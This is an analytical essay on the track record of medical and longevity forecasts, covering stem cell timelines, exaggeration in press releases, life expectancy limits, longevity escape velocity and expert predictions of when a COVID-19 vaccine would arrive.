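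One study compared 13,249 newspaper articles with 3,404 registered clinical trials. The articles were mostly about embryonic stem cells and diseases of the brain and nerves. The trials mostly used blood-forming stem cells, often in established treatments for cancer. Only 639 trials tested something new, 69 of those concerned neurological conditions, and one of the 69 used embryonic cells. The company running that trial stopped it after treating four patients. Newspaper coverage peaked in 2001 and 2005, when President Bush's limits on embryo research were in dispute, so politics affected the amount of coverage more than medicine did.

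In a 2015 study in *Science Translational Medicine*, Kalina Kamenova and Timothy Caulfield examined 307 articles on stem cell therapies published between 2010 and 2013 in major newspapers in Canada, the United States and Britain. Of the articles that gave a timeline, 69% said treatments would be available within five to ten years or sooner. Kamenova and Caulfield urged scientists to be more realistic when speaking to reporters.

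All of those deadlines had passed by the end of 2023. Some forecasts of this kind were right, since European regulators approved a stem cell treatment for burned eyes in 2015. But the FDA didn't approve a therapy made from mesenchymal stem cells, the type used in most of the new trials, until December 2024, and it treats a complication of transplants. People with Parkinson's disease or spinal injuries, whom the newspapers often wrote about, were still waiting. The 69% covers only articles that gave a timeline, and a reporter who spoke to a cautious scientist may have left the date out.

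The same researcher can give both an early date and a late one. Bubela and colleagues quote the stem cell biologist George Daley as expecting effective products in perhaps 10 to 15 years, but also as saying that it may take "the better part of this century" to harness cells fully as medicines. The two statements are compatible because a first product is a much smaller achievement than a mature technology, but most editors would still choose the earlier date.

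Forecasts of "five to ten years" are common well beyond stem cell research. Slate's *When Is That Breakthrough Technology Coming?* (2017) lists 81 predictions with that range or one close to it. Slate suggests the range is near enough to excite people and far enough away that hardly anyone will check. Its journalists searched for the phrase, so the list can't show how often such forecasts fail. Some of the medical predictions did well. A doctor said in 2016 that food allergies would be treatable in five to ten years, and the FDA approved a treatment for peanut allergy in 2020 and a drug for several food allergies in 2024. A researcher said the same year that his work would eliminate the need for chemotherapy within ten years, which it has not. In 2013 a virologist said a norovirus vaccine was "probably closer to 10" years away, and ten years later there was none.

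Clinical development alone takes a median of ten years. A forecast of five to ten years is therefore reasonable for a treatment already in large trials, but a treatment that has only worked in mice would meet it only if nothing went wrong.

### Exaggeration in press releases

Much of the exaggeration that scientists often blame on journalists is already in the material journalists receive. Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014), in the *BMJ*, compared 462 press releases on health research from 20 leading British universities with the original papers and with 668 news stories that followed, looking for claims that went further than the papers did.

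| Type of exaggeration | Share of press releases | News stories, if the release exaggerated | News stories, if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal result applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The third row matters most for timelines because a reader who thinks a result in mice already applies to people will leave out years of trials. The 1995 newspaper stories about animal research had the same weakness.

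Sumner and colleagues compared claims with papers and did not study dates. Their study was also observational. An overexcited scientist might have misled the press officer and the reporter separately, in which case a sober press release would not have helped much. Even so, the gap between 86% and 10% is hard to explain if journalists were inventing most of the exaggeration. The study found little sign that exaggerated releases won more coverage, so universities may have been giving up accuracy without gaining publicity.

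### Missed targets that helped

Defenders of ambitious targets say that targets should not be judged as forecasts. When the cancer research society endorsed the 2015 goal, it said of the goal's feasibility that "we'll never know unless we try". The American Cancer Society argues more carefully that a good goal lies between what would happen anyway and a demand so unrealistic that it paralyses people. By that standard, a 26% fall is a partial success, while von Eschenbach's goal was well outside the useful range.

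Missed targets can still lead to useful programmes and research. *The Promise of Comprehensive Cancer Control* (Friedman, 2009) recounts that health officials concluded they needed broader cooperation when it became clear in the mid-1990s that NCI would miss its target for 2000. The government began funding cancer control plans in five states and one tribal health board in 1998, and eventually supported 65 programmes. Clinton also announced a vaccine research centre in the speech that set the AIDS vaccine target. It hasn't produced an HIV vaccine, but its scientists later helped design one of the first COVID-19 vaccines.

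Nobody can show how much of this depended on setting a date. Smoking among American men had been falling for two decades before NCI chose its target, and we can't observe what would have happened without one. The Alzheimer's plan is probably the best case for a deadline, because the law tied annual budget estimates to the plan and spending rose about eightfold. But it only supports using targets to raise money. The extra spending did not help families who read "by 2025" as a prediction and planned around it. Bubela and colleagues point to a worse harm, which is that clinics sell unproven stem cell treatments to patients who believe the science is further along than it is.

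### Telling a target from a belief

Sometimes a speaker means a date as both a target and a forecast. When asked in May 2003 whether 2015 was a goal or a promise, von Eschenbach told The Cancer Letter that it was an attainable goal and that his promise was to stay committed to it, which sounds like a target. In the same interview he also said "This is doable by 2015", and a month later he denied that it was "an unrealistic expectation". These later 2 remarks are statements of belief, so it is fair to score them as wrong.

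It helps to find out how a target was set. NCI's target for 2000 rested on a calculation of what could happen if everybody followed the institute's recommendations. The American Cancer Society derived its goal for 2035 by applying the cancer trends of college graduates to the whole population. Both methods estimate what is possible rather than what is likely. A round number can be another sign that a target is not a forecast. NCI in the 1980s, the American Cancer Society in 1996 and the White House in 2022 all chose 50%, although they had different tools and time frames ranging from about 15 to 25 years.

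A reader can also ask what the speaker wants from the audience, such as a vote in Congress or an investment in an AI company, and whether the date would change without the money. If it would, the date is part of a request for support. Asking the speaker for a probability is even better. An honest official could say either "We will halve deaths by 2000" or "there is a 10% chance that we will halve deaths by 2000", but a patient could learn what to expect only from the second statement.

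Institutions that set targets often publish ordinary forecasts as well, usually for people who have to plan. The American Cancer Society publishes an annual estimate of U.S. cancer deaths that assumes no exceptional effort to reduce them. For 2024 it projected a little over 611,000 deaths, and the final count was 619,876. Forecasting the coming year is far easier than forecasting 2035, but an error of just over 1% shows that the society can forecast well when it is trying to.

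## Longevity forecasts and supposed limits to lifespan

Governments forecast life expectancy to budget for pensions, so they gain little from making exciting predictions. Even so, their long-range forecasts were much less accurate than the American Cancer Society's forecasts of the next year's cancer deaths, mostly because they underestimated how long people would live. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency's *Perspectives on Mortality Forecasting* (2006) acknowledges that demographers had in recent decades underestimated the gains in survival after age 60.

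A smaller group of forecasters has made the opposite mistake. They predicted treatments that would let people live to 150 or even 1,000, and so far their dates have been too early.

Life expectancy at birth, as official statistics usually give it, is the average age at which this year's babies would die if death rates at every age stayed as they are now. This average can rise a long way without anyone breaking the record for the longest life.

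### Ceilings that people had already passed

In 1928 Louis Dublin, a statistician at an American life insurer, estimated how low the death rate in each age group could go without "radical innovations". He arrived at a maximum life expectancy of 64.75 years, when the American figure was about 57. He had no data for New Zealand, where non-Maori women had already reached 65.93 years in 1921.

In *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (2002), the demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel collected ceilings of this kind published from 1928 to 1990 and found that life expectancy had exceeded them an average of five years after publication. The table gives four examples, two of them from a longer version of the article in the Swedish volume.

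| Forecast | Claimed limit | Who passed it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Dublin, 1928 | 64.75 years | New Zealand's non-Maori women, by 1921 |
| Whelpton and colleagues, 1947 | 72.1 years for native-born white American men by 2000 | White American men, late 1980s |
| Frejka, 1973 | 77.5 years | Swedish women, 1970s |
| Olshansky and colleagues, 1990 | 35 more years at age 50 | Japanese women, 1996 |

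These forecasters relied on their own judgement of how far death rates could fall, and thought medicine could do little about old age. They had some reason to think so, because the risk that an 85-year-old Swede would die within the year had hardly changed before 1950. For women, it then fell from about 17% to 7% by 2018, according to *Demographic Perspectives on the Rise of Longevity* (Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher, 2020). Usable data on deaths after 85 did not exist until the 1990s, so earlier forecasters could easily miss the improvement.

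Official forecasters had a mixed record. In 1997 Japan's forecasters expected life expectancy for both sexes combined to reach 82.95 years in 2050, but it reached that level in the early 2010s, almost forty years early. Oeppen and Vaupel were just as scornful of the US Social Security Administration, which in 1999 forecast 83.9 years for American women in 2070, but that forecast has held up well. A steady rise towards it would have put American women at about 81 in 2024, and the actual figure was 81.4.

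### The straight line

In 1840 Swedish women had the highest national life expectancy in the world, at a little over 45 years. By the start of this century Japanese women held the record, at almost 85. In between, the lead passed from country to country, but the women's record rose along a nearly straight line, by 0.243 years (about three months) per calendar year. The men's record rose by 0.222 years per calendar year.

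The Swedish volume offers a partial explanation. If death rates at every age fall by N% a year, Oeppen and Vaupel write, life expectancy in a long-lived country rises by about N years per decade. This works because an adult's risk of dying goes up by roughly 10% with each year of age. When all death rates fall by 1%, a 70-year-old has the risk that someone about a tenth of a year younger had the year before. As a rule of thumb:

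Years gained per calendar year ≈ annual fall in death rates ÷ rise in death rates per year of age

A 2.5% annual fall in death rates therefore adds 0.25 years to life expectancy each year, close to the rate at which record life expectancy has risen. But the rule fits a population in which most people die old. Before 1950 most of the gain came from saving children and young adults, so the rule can't explain why the line was also straight in the nineteenth century. Vaupel and colleagues concede that nobody understands the causes well.

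Oeppen and Vaupel recommended extending the historical trend in record life expectancy, which would take it to 100 in about six decades. So far the record has fallen short of that trend. Japanese women's life expectancy was 84.6 years in 2000, and the historical slope would have raised it to about 90.4 by 2024. It reached 87.1, no higher than in 2016. The pandemic accounts for some of the shortfall, but the slowdown began earlier. In 2020 Vaupel and colleagues still described a steady rise of almost 2.5 years per decade, from 46 in 1840 to 87 in 2016. That is a fair average for the full 176 years, but the pace over the last 16 was only about 1.6 years per decade.

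Other demographers had doubted the line. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?* argues that the pace varied with the causes of progress, and was slower when doctors were reducing heart disease than when they were fighting infections. In the Swedish volume, Ronald Lee and Juha Alho point out that individual countries rarely stay on the record line for long. A forecaster who extends the record for Japan assumes either that Japan will be an exception or that another country will take over.

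### Evidence of a slowdown

S. Jay Olshansky, the demographer whose 1990 limit appears in the table, thinks he has turned out to be right. He argues that saving a baby adds perhaps 80 years of life, while saving a 90-year-old from one disease adds few, because another disease soon follows. In the American Federation for Aging Research webinar *How Realistic is a 100 year life*, he recalled that in 1990 he had put the likely maximum life expectancy at about 85 years, or 88 for women and 82 for men.

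Olshansky and three colleagues tested this in 2024 with death records from 1990 to 2019 for the eight countries with the longest-lived people, plus Hong Kong and the United States. Life expectancy in the longest-lived populations had risen by an average of six and a half years, according to UIC Today's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*, and the gains were shrinking. Smithsonian magazine's *Human lifespan might be about to hit a ceiling, experts say* quotes Olshansky as saying the outcome was "exactly as we had predicted".

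Oeppen and Vaupel had counted the same 1990 paper among the failures. Both verdicts are defensible because the paper made more than one forecast. Japanese women exceeded its limit of 35 more years of life expectancy at age 50 within six years, but its forecast that gains would slow has come true. Its limit for both sexes combined was a life expectancy of 85, which is about Hong Kong's current level. The next decade should show whether 85 is a real ceiling.

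According to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, the 2024 study defines radical life extension as a gain of about 0.3 years per year. That is a demanding test for the study's opponents. Record life expectancy rose by only 0.243 years per year, so even Oeppen and Vaupel's forecast would not have counted as radical. The average gain of six and a half years over 29 years works out to 0.22 a year, which isn't far below the historical pace, although South Korea was still catching up and raised the average.

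The two camps disagree widely on how many children will reach 100. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* gives Olshansky's estimates that, among children born in 2019, 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys in Hong Kong will reach 100, compared with 3.1% of girls and 1.3% of boys in the United States. Vaupel and colleagues calculated that half of American children born in 2015 would reach 100 and half of Japanese children born that year would reach 108. Neither team's assumption about mortality is a good central forecast. Olshansky's team used the death rates of 2019, as if medicine would make no progress during these children's lives. Vaupel's team assumed that life expectancy would keep rising by two years per decade for a century.

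Dmitri Jdanov and Domantas Jasilionis replied to Olshansky in the same journal with *Optimistic versus pessimistic scenarios for future life expectancy*. They agree that progress will be harder, but say forecasters should also consider hopeful scenarios based on history and on the longest-lived groups within countries. If such groups already live several years longer than the national average, others may be able to catch up without any new science.

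A year later, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) tried a method that avoids some of these problems. In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, they studied cohort life expectancy in 23 rich countries. This is how long all the people born in a given year actually live, on average. For cohorts born after 1938, it has to be forecast because many of their members are still alive.

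Among people born from 1900 to 1938, life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. Andrade and colleagues used six forecasting methods to complete the records of people born from 1939 to 2000. All six gave slower gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years, a reduction of 37% to 52%. In these forecasts, no cohort reaches an average lifespan of 100, which people born in 1980 would have reached at the earlier pace.

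Forecasts of this kind have often been too low, so the researchers tested five of their methods on people born from 1919 to 1938, whose lifespans they already knew. Some methods did give forecasts that were too low, but in the leading country the error was 13% to 79% as large as the slowdown they were trying to explain. The popular Lee–Carter method, at 79%, provides weak evidence of a slowdown because its usual error could account for most of it. The other methods provide stronger evidence because their errors were smaller.

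The best evidence doesn't depend on forecasts, because it concerns ages that everyone in the study had already passed. In Switzerland, 54% of the slowdown came from deaths before age five and 70% from deaths before 20. Child deaths had fallen so far that further declines could add little to life expectancy. When Andrade and colleagues doubled the assumed pace of future progress at every age, the Swiss gain rose from 0.20 to 0.32 years per birth year, still well below the 0.52 for earlier cohorts.

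None of this proves a biological limit, and Andrade and colleagues don't claim one. *Mortality postponement and compression at older ages in human cohorts* finds that for people born between 1910 and 1950, deaths are moving to higher ages, which could produce new records for the longest life. Gains in average lifespan can slow at the same time, because few people live long enough to benefit.

### Longevity escape velocity

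Some forecasters expect medicine to escape this arithmetic by reaching longevity escape velocity, the point at which medical progress adds at least one year to remaining life expectancy every calendar year. If a 70-year-old can expect 16 more years and a 71-year-old 15.3, a woman who is 70 today will have 15.3 years left when she turns 71 if medicine makes no progress, and about 15.4 if it progresses at today's pace. At escape velocity she would have at least 16.3, more than the 16 she has now.

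de Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, calculated what this requires. Aubrey de Grey, a British researcher who wants to repair the damage that builds up with age, put the necessary fall in death rates at about 10% a year. The rule of thumb above gives the same answer, since 10% divided by 10% is one year per year. Death rates at 65 and over in the populations Olshansky studied improved by 30.2% between 1990 and 2019, according to Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century*. That is about 1.2% a year, so progress would have to become roughly eight times as fast.

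Death rates would also have to keep falling that fast. After twenty years of 10% annual falls, the yearly risk of death for 85-year-old Swedish women would drop from 7% to under 1%. The previous fall, from 17% to 7%, took 68 years. Almost all of the improvement has to come at old ages because so few people in rich countries now die young.

In 2004, de Grey was cautious about dates for humans. He thought effective treatments were probably "at least 25 years" away and that it "could certainly be 100 years". He was bolder about mice, and saw a high probability of "robust mouse rejuvenation" within ten years if funders provided perhaps $100 million a year. He also defined success well, as trebling the remaining lifespan of healthy mice from a long-lived strain that had already lived two-thirds of their normal lifespan. In a scenario published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, mice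 treated from age two would be living to five instead of three by 2015.

Nobody had done this by 2015, but the forecast was conditional on funding that hadn't arrived. De Grey's own foundation spent only a few million dollars a year, so strictly speaking nobody can score the forecast. A forecaster who makes a date conditional on funding honestly states what the work needs, but also can't be proved wrong if the money never arrives.

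In *Modest and dramatic human life extension*, de Grey (2006) suggested that human treatments might follow those in mice by only a couple of decades, which pointed to the mid-2030s. In 2021 he gave a 50% chance of reaching longevity escape velocity by 2036. This forecast is more useful than most in the field, though its Brier score will be 0.25 whether or not it comes true.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave a much earlier date. In a 2001 essay he wrote that "we will be adding more than a year every year within ten years". In 2011 American life expectancy at birth was 78.7 years, the same as in 2010, and life expectancy at 65 rose by about a tenth of a year. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029, according to Dan Luu, a software engineer who has scored the predictions of well-known futurists. The predicted breakthrough was therefore 13 years away in 2016, after being at most ten years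 away in 2001. In 2024 Kurzweil told *The Guardian* that the breakthrough would come in the early 2030s. Some executives of AI companies now make similar claims about lifespan.

Luu attributes Kurzweil's error to both his starting figure and his method. Kurzweil wrote that humanity was already adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, but the true figure was about 0.3 years for the world and 0.2 for the United States. Much of the world's gain came from poor countries catching up, which shows little about how long the longest-lived people can live. Kurzweil also assumed that the annual gains would keep growing, as they had since the eighteenth century, although American life expectancy had risen at a roughly constant or slowing rate since 1950.

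### A bet on 150

Steven Austad, a biologist who studies ageing, said in 2000 that the first person to live to 150 was probably already alive. Olshansky disagreed, and the two made a bet. Each put $150 into an investment fund and added another $150 in 2016. If someone alive in 2000 reaches 150 by 2150 with a sound mind, Austad's heirs collect the money. Otherwise, Olshansky's heirs do. They hoped the original $300 would grow to about $500 million, which requires a return of roughly 10% a year for 150 years.

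Extending the trend in record life expectancy would favour Austad. Discover's *Staying Alive* reports Vaupel's calculation that average lifespan in industrialised countries would reach 122.5 by 2150, which would make 150-year-olds common. The record for individual lifespan favours Olshansky. Jeanne Calment died in 1997 aged 122 years and 164 days, and nobody has come close since. Vaupel and colleagues found that the age of the world's oldest person had been rising by about 0.12 years per year. If the record rose at that pace from Calment's age, it would reach about 141 in 2150.

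Austad bases his case on mouse experiments rather than on either trend. As moderator of the AFAR webinar, he said that a mouse of two and a half years used to count as very old, and that researchers can now produce mice that live to four and a half. The same proportional gain in humans would be more than enough for someone to reach 150. But the longest-lived laboratory mice are mostly mutants, altered from birth, and nobody can do that to people who are already alive. Even de Grey, an advocate of radical life extension, argued in 2004 that long-lived species would gain proportionally less than mice from drugs that imitate a low-calorie diet.

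The two sides are closer than the bet suggests. Olshansky and his colleagues, quoted in Medical Brief, write that radical life extension is implausible "until it becomes possible to modulate the biological rate of ageing", and they are optimistic about research towards that. The two sides still disagree about whether such a treatment will arrive soon enough for people born by 2000, and whether it will be strong enough.

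Olshansky has also been right partly for the wrong reason. In 2005 he and his colleagues warned that obesity could give American children shorter lives than their parents, and he told the AFAR audience that this had happened. American life expectancy stalled and then dipped after 2014, but Vaupel and colleagues attribute this mainly to deaths before 65 from causes such as opioid misuse. By 2024 life expectancy had risen to a record 79.0 years.

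### Resveratrol and the drugs that followed

Resveratrol, a compound found in red wine, was for a while the most famous candidate for slowing ageing. In the 1990s Leonard Guarente's laboratory at MIT found that yeast lived longer with extra copies of a gene for a sirtuin, a protein that helps cells respond to stress. In 2003 David Sinclair, who had trained with Guarente, and his colleagues reported that resveratrol activated sirtuins and lengthened the life of yeast by up to 70%. In 2004 de Grey wrote that Sinclair and other prominent researchers were seeking drugs to mimic a low-calorie diet, and that people often predicted such drugs would lengthen human life by 20%, even if treatment began in middle age.

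In 2006 Sinclair's team found that resveratrol helped obese mice live longer. Two years later GSK paid $720 million for Sirtris, a company he had co-founded to develop sirtuin drugs. But resveratrol then failed to extend the lives of mice on a normal diet. In 2010 Pfizer scientists reported that Sirtris's compounds seemed to activate their target sirtuin only because of a fluorescent tag used in the test, though Sinclair's team later showed that the effect could occur without the tag. Also in 2010, GSK stopped a trial of a resveratrol pill in blood cancer after several patients developed kidney failure. GSK closed Sirtris's offices in 2013. A one-year trial in 119 people with Alzheimer's disease, published in 2015, found that patients' brains shrank faster on resveratrol than on a placebo.

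The resveratrol forecast appears to have been wrong about the drug itself as well as the timing. Rapamycin, a transplant drug that few people linked with long life in 2003, has a much better record in mice. In 2009 three American laboratories reported that it extended the lives of mice even when treatment began at 20 months, well past middle age.

Human trials are at an early stage. A drug related to rapamycin failed in 2019 to prevent respiratory illness in older people, and a drug meant to clear worn-out "senescent" cells failed against knee arthritis in 2020. In a 48-week trial of just over 100 healthy adults, published in 2025, rapamycin did not reduce deep belly fat, its main target. Researchers have spent about a decade trying to fund a trial of metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, in 3,000 people aged 65 to 79. The trial would measure how soon they develop age-related diseases over six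 years, so even if it started in 2027, there would be no result before 2033.

*Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* describes a newer approach, epigenetic reprogramming, which uses the technology behind cloning to return old cells to a younger state. In January 2026 the FDA allowed Life Biosciences, another company that Sinclair co-founded, to begin testing such a treatment in people. The trial is for eye diseases that damage the optic nerve and can't show whether the treatment extends life.

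No regulator has yet approved a drug to slow human ageing. In an article written in 1987 and published in 1988, Mike Darwin and Steve Harris expected the first drugs for "rejuvenating" the brain by the early years of this century, according to Fight Aging!'s *Overestimating the Near Future*. Clinical development takes a median of ten years, so a drug that is not already in trials is unlikely to reach patients by Kurzweil's latest date.

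### When extending a trend worked

For most of the twentieth century, extrapolating the trend in record life expectancy would have given more accurate forecasts than experts gave when they named a ceiling. The trend combined many kinds of progress, and when gains from one slowed, gains from another followed. Clean water and vaccines came before blood pressure pills, and a forecaster in 1930 could have roughly predicted the overall gain without foreseeing the pills. Dublin excluded "radical innovations" from his calculation, so he was in effect forecasting that there would be none.

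The method began to fail when death rates before the age of five had little further to fall. Among Swiss people born from 1900 to 1938, life expectancy rose by 0.52 years with each birth year, and falling death rates before the age of five accounted for 0.24 of those years. For people born later, they added 0.07 years. A forecaster in 2000 could have seen this by splitting the gains by age, and Olshansky did much the same a decade earlier. He was too pessimistic about how far old-age death rates could fall, but he was right that they would have to fall faster for life expectancy to keep rising at the old pace.

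Kurzweil's forecast required annual gains in life expectancy to increase fivefold within a decade, from 0.2 years to a full year, and the recent data showed no sign of such an acceleration.

Anyone who extends a trend, including a trend in AI test scores, has to choose which quantity to extend. Vaupel and colleagues used data from 1960 to 2017 to project Japanese women's life expectancy in 2070. They got 96.6 years by extending the fall in death rates and 102.8 years by extending the rise in life expectancy itself. The second projection had a 95% range of 90.5 to 115.4 years, which includes both a near standstill and a gain of almost three decades.

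## Medical advances that came early or were not foreseen

The demographers who proposed limits to life expectancy were too pessimistic, and their errors often went unnoticed for years. Many vaccine experts were also too pessimistic in 2020, but they learned within months that they were wrong.

### When experts expected a COVID-19 vaccine

Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2020), in *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines*, asked 28 vaccine specialists for their best, soonest and latest estimates of when three milestones would occur. The specialists answered in late June and early July 2020. Most worked in Canada, and their median experience was 25 years. The table compares their median estimates, as reported in McGill Reporter's *Expert opinion*, with what happened.

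| Milestone in the US or Canada | Soonest | Best estimate | Latest | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trial with at least 5,000 people reports results | December 2020 | March 2021 | July 2021 | 9 November 2020 |
| People at highest risk can get a vaccine | February 2021 | March–April 2021 | December 2021 | 14 December 2020 |
| The general public can get a vaccine | June 2021 | September–October 2021 | July 2022 | 19 April 2021 |

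The first date, when Pfizer announced its early trial results, comes from a list of events in *COVID-19 vaccine perceptions in the initial phases of US vaccine roll-out*. The date of the first American vaccinations comes from *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the GAO, the US government's auditor. At a briefing on 19 April, the White House (2021) announced that everyone aged 16 or over was now eligible and that half of American adults had had a dose.

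All three milestones came before the median estimate of their earliest date. The three misses amount to one error, because a vaccine that passes its trial early will usually reach people early too.

The specialists also gave a 40% chance that the first large trial would fail and a 30% chance that the first widely used vaccine would receive the FDA's strongest warning. Neither happened, so their Brier scores were 0.16 and 0.09, both better than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. Two events are too few to show much, but the specialists seem to have been better at judging whether a vaccine would work than when it would arrive.

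*Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2022) reports the answers of about 2,000 lay Americans and Canadians to the same questions. The respondents' median dates for public availability were August and September 2021, close to the specialists' answer, but 38% chose a date earlier than the specialists' soonest estimate. That group included people who thought the public could already get a vaccine, so it was not better informed. Lay respondents as a whole put the chance of a failed first trial at 55%.

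### A model with a 50% date

By October 2020, several COVID-19 vaccines were in large trials. For *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions*, a Center for Global Development paper, McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues (2020) interviewed 16 experts and fed their answers into a model that simulated thousands of possible futures. The model put the chance of "a vaccine safe and efficacious enough to win approval from a stringent regulator" at under 2% by the end of 2020, 50% by the end of April 2021 and 85% by the end of 2021.

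"Approval" here included marketing authorisations, conditional or not, but excluded emergency authorisations, so the American emergency authorisations of December 2020 don't resolve the forecast. However, the European Union, whose regulator is stringent under the paper's definition, granted Pfizer's vaccine a conditional marketing authorisation on 21 December 2020. The forecast probability of approval by then was below 2%, which gives a Brier score of at least 0.96, close to the worst possible. If only full FDA approval counted, which came in August 2021, the 50% date would look slightly too early.

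Phase 3 trials of simple vaccines had taken an average of 2.3 years. The experts expected the COVID-19 trials to be faster, most likely taking nine months, but Pfizer's trial produced its first results in less than four.

They also underestimated the newest technology, believing that established methods, particularly vaccines made from pieces of viral protein, were the most likely to succeed. But the first two vaccines the FDA authorised used messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries genetic instructions that the recipient's cells use to make the viral protein. In January 2021, GAO rated the two protein vaccines as the least advanced of the six candidates in the American programme.

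The forecast for manufacturing was further off. McDonnell and colleagues expected that companies would probably need more than a year to make enough doses for the world's 50 million medical staff. By early February 2021 countries had given over 100 million doses, enough for two per medical worker, though many went to other people. But most of the experts were right to expect that the first vaccines would not end the pandemic on their own. By late 2021 new variants were infecting many vaccinated people.

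### Forecasting crowds and official dates

Professional forecasters did no better at first. Good Judgment, a company that sells predictions from forecasters with strong records, asked when the United States would have distributed enough doses of an FDA-approved vaccine for 25 million people. On 25 May 2020, its forecasters gave a 9% chance of this happening by the end of March 2021, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Covid-19 Vaccine Is a Long Way Off, Forecasters Say*. Manufacturers had released 63.7 million doses by 31 January, more than the 50 million needed. If an emergency authorisation counts as approval, the forecasters were wrong, and their Brier score for May would be 0.83.

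Dattani (2020), a forecaster writing in UnHerd, reports that the forecasters' probability rose from 5% in May to 70% in September and 98% in December. She asks whether they should have seen more of this coming. They probably should have, because a consistent forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Someone at 5% in May must therefore think there is at most a 7% chance of being at 70% in September, since 0.07 × 70% is already about 5%. But the main news over the summer was that the virus kept spreading and that early trials went fairly well, and each of these was more than 7% likely.

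Dattani suspects that forecasters relied too much on normal development times and on experts who were trying to manage expectations. Experts may lose the public's trust if they promise a vaccine too early, but few people complain when one arrives ahead of schedule. The officials who set cancer targets had the opposite incentive. In an article published in August, Dattani herself put the most likely date for a vaccine around February 2021, which was almost exactly right, though people are more likely to write afterwards about forecasts that succeeded.

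Other forecasts were also too late. In *When will a vaccine targeted at the 2019 novel coronavirus*, a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, 138 people predicted when 10 million people would have received a vaccine. Their median was 8 September 2021, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2021 to June 2022. The number passed 10 million in the first half of January 2021, and Metaculus resolved the question on 30 January. A science writer recalled in Prospect's *The vaccine* that he had talked to experts for an essay in April 2020 and given 18 months as the likely minimum.

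Virus researchers were somewhat more hopeful. In May 2020, Cabral, Braga and Mota surveyed more than 1,000 of them for *Expert Opinions on the Most Promising Treatments and Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19* (2021). About 63% thought a vaccine was likely within 18 months, and 24% thought it would probably take longer. A vaccine arrived almost a year before the 18 months were up.

American officials named much earlier dates. In June 2020, the US health department (HHS) set a goal of delivering 300 million doses by January 2021 in its fact sheet *Explaining Operation Warp Speed*. By 30 December the government had shipped about 12.4 million, or 4% of the goal, according to Axios' *Federal watchdog finds lack of data, resources impede COVID response* (2021). A later version of the page, HHS's *Fact Sheet*, kept the 300 million target but required only "the initial doses" by January, which the programme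 delivered.

The officials were therefore far too optimistic about the number of doses but right about when the first ones would arrive. They also had some control over the outcome, because the government had committed about $13 billion to vaccines by the end of 2020.

### Why earlier vaccines were a poor guide

*Development of vaccines for SARS-CoV-2*, a review from August 2020, called a timeline of 12 to 18 months "highly optimistic" and noted that the rotavirus and HPV vaccines had each taken 15 years. The comparison was sensible, but most of those years were not needed to find out whether the vaccines worked.

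Much of the time in vaccine development is normally spent waiting, because developers finish one stage, study the results and then raise money for the next. One company told GAO that it usually takes six months to review phase 2 data before starting phase 3, but that it took three weeks for COVID-19. Every company in the American programme that began phase 3 did so before its phase 1 trial had ended. Developers also normally delay large-scale production until they know a vaccine works, because they may otherwise have to throw the doses away. In 2020 the government paid for much of this production in advance. A chart in the Department of Defense's *Operation Warp Speed Accelerated Vaccine Process* gives 73 months for a typical vaccine, including 15 for manufacturing, and 14 months for the accelerated plan.

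Lack of money had slowed earlier vaccines as well. In *Barriers Influencing Vaccine Development Timelines*, experts ranked poor financial returns as the greatest obstacle to vaccine development in general. A company that expects little profit has no reason to run stages in parallel, because it might pay for a phase 3 trial that the phase 2 results would have ruled out.

A vaccine trial must also wait for participants to become infected, and in 2020 this happened unusually fast. Pfizer's trial enrolled about 44,000 people, half of whom received a placebo. In under four months it recorded 170 cases of COVID-19, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccinated group, so the vaccine's efficacy was 1 − 8/162, or about 95%. The Thai HIV vaccine trial took three and a half years to record 125 infections among 16,000 people. If COVID-19 had faded in the summer of 2020, the result for an equally good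 vaccine might have come years later, so forecasting the date correctly required predicting the epidemic as well as the science.

SARS-CoV-2 was also an easier target than most people feared. The experts McDonnell and colleagues interviewed rated the difficulty at 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 10. Most infected people recover and then have some protection, so the immune system can clear the virus, whereas it almost never clears HIV. *Pandemics and the English Language* warns against crediting the speed of COVID-19 vaccine development to exceptional people, because equally able scientists have worked on HIV vaccines for almost 40 years and on malaria vaccines for at least 60. More money and parallel trials would not have made Heckler's 1984 forecast of an HIV vaccine come true.

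Attrition figures could also mislead because they describe single products, while the public needed only one vaccine to succeed. The review from August 2020 gives failure rates for each stage that imply a success rate of about 11% for a product entering human trials. At the time of the McGill survey, 22 candidates were in human trials. If each had an 11% chance and failures were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 92%. Failures were not independent, since most of the vaccines targeted the same protein, and this would lower the estimate. But many candidates had already passed the first stage, which would raise it.

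### Work done before 2020

Chinese scientists shared the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and by the end of the year at least ten vaccines had some form of authorisation, according to *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race*. Researchers had already solved several of the hardest problems before January, so counting from then makes vaccine development look faster than it was.

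| Year | Earlier work | Use in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman show that altering one building block of mRNA prevents a strong inflammatory reaction | Both Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines contain altered mRNA |
| 2013 | US government scientists fix a protein of RSV, a common lung virus, in the shape it has before it enters a cell, which produces better antibodies | The same principle applied to the coronavirus spike protein |
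| 2017 | Researchers stabilise the spike protein of the MERS coronavirus with two small changes | Pfizer and Moderna made the same two changes |
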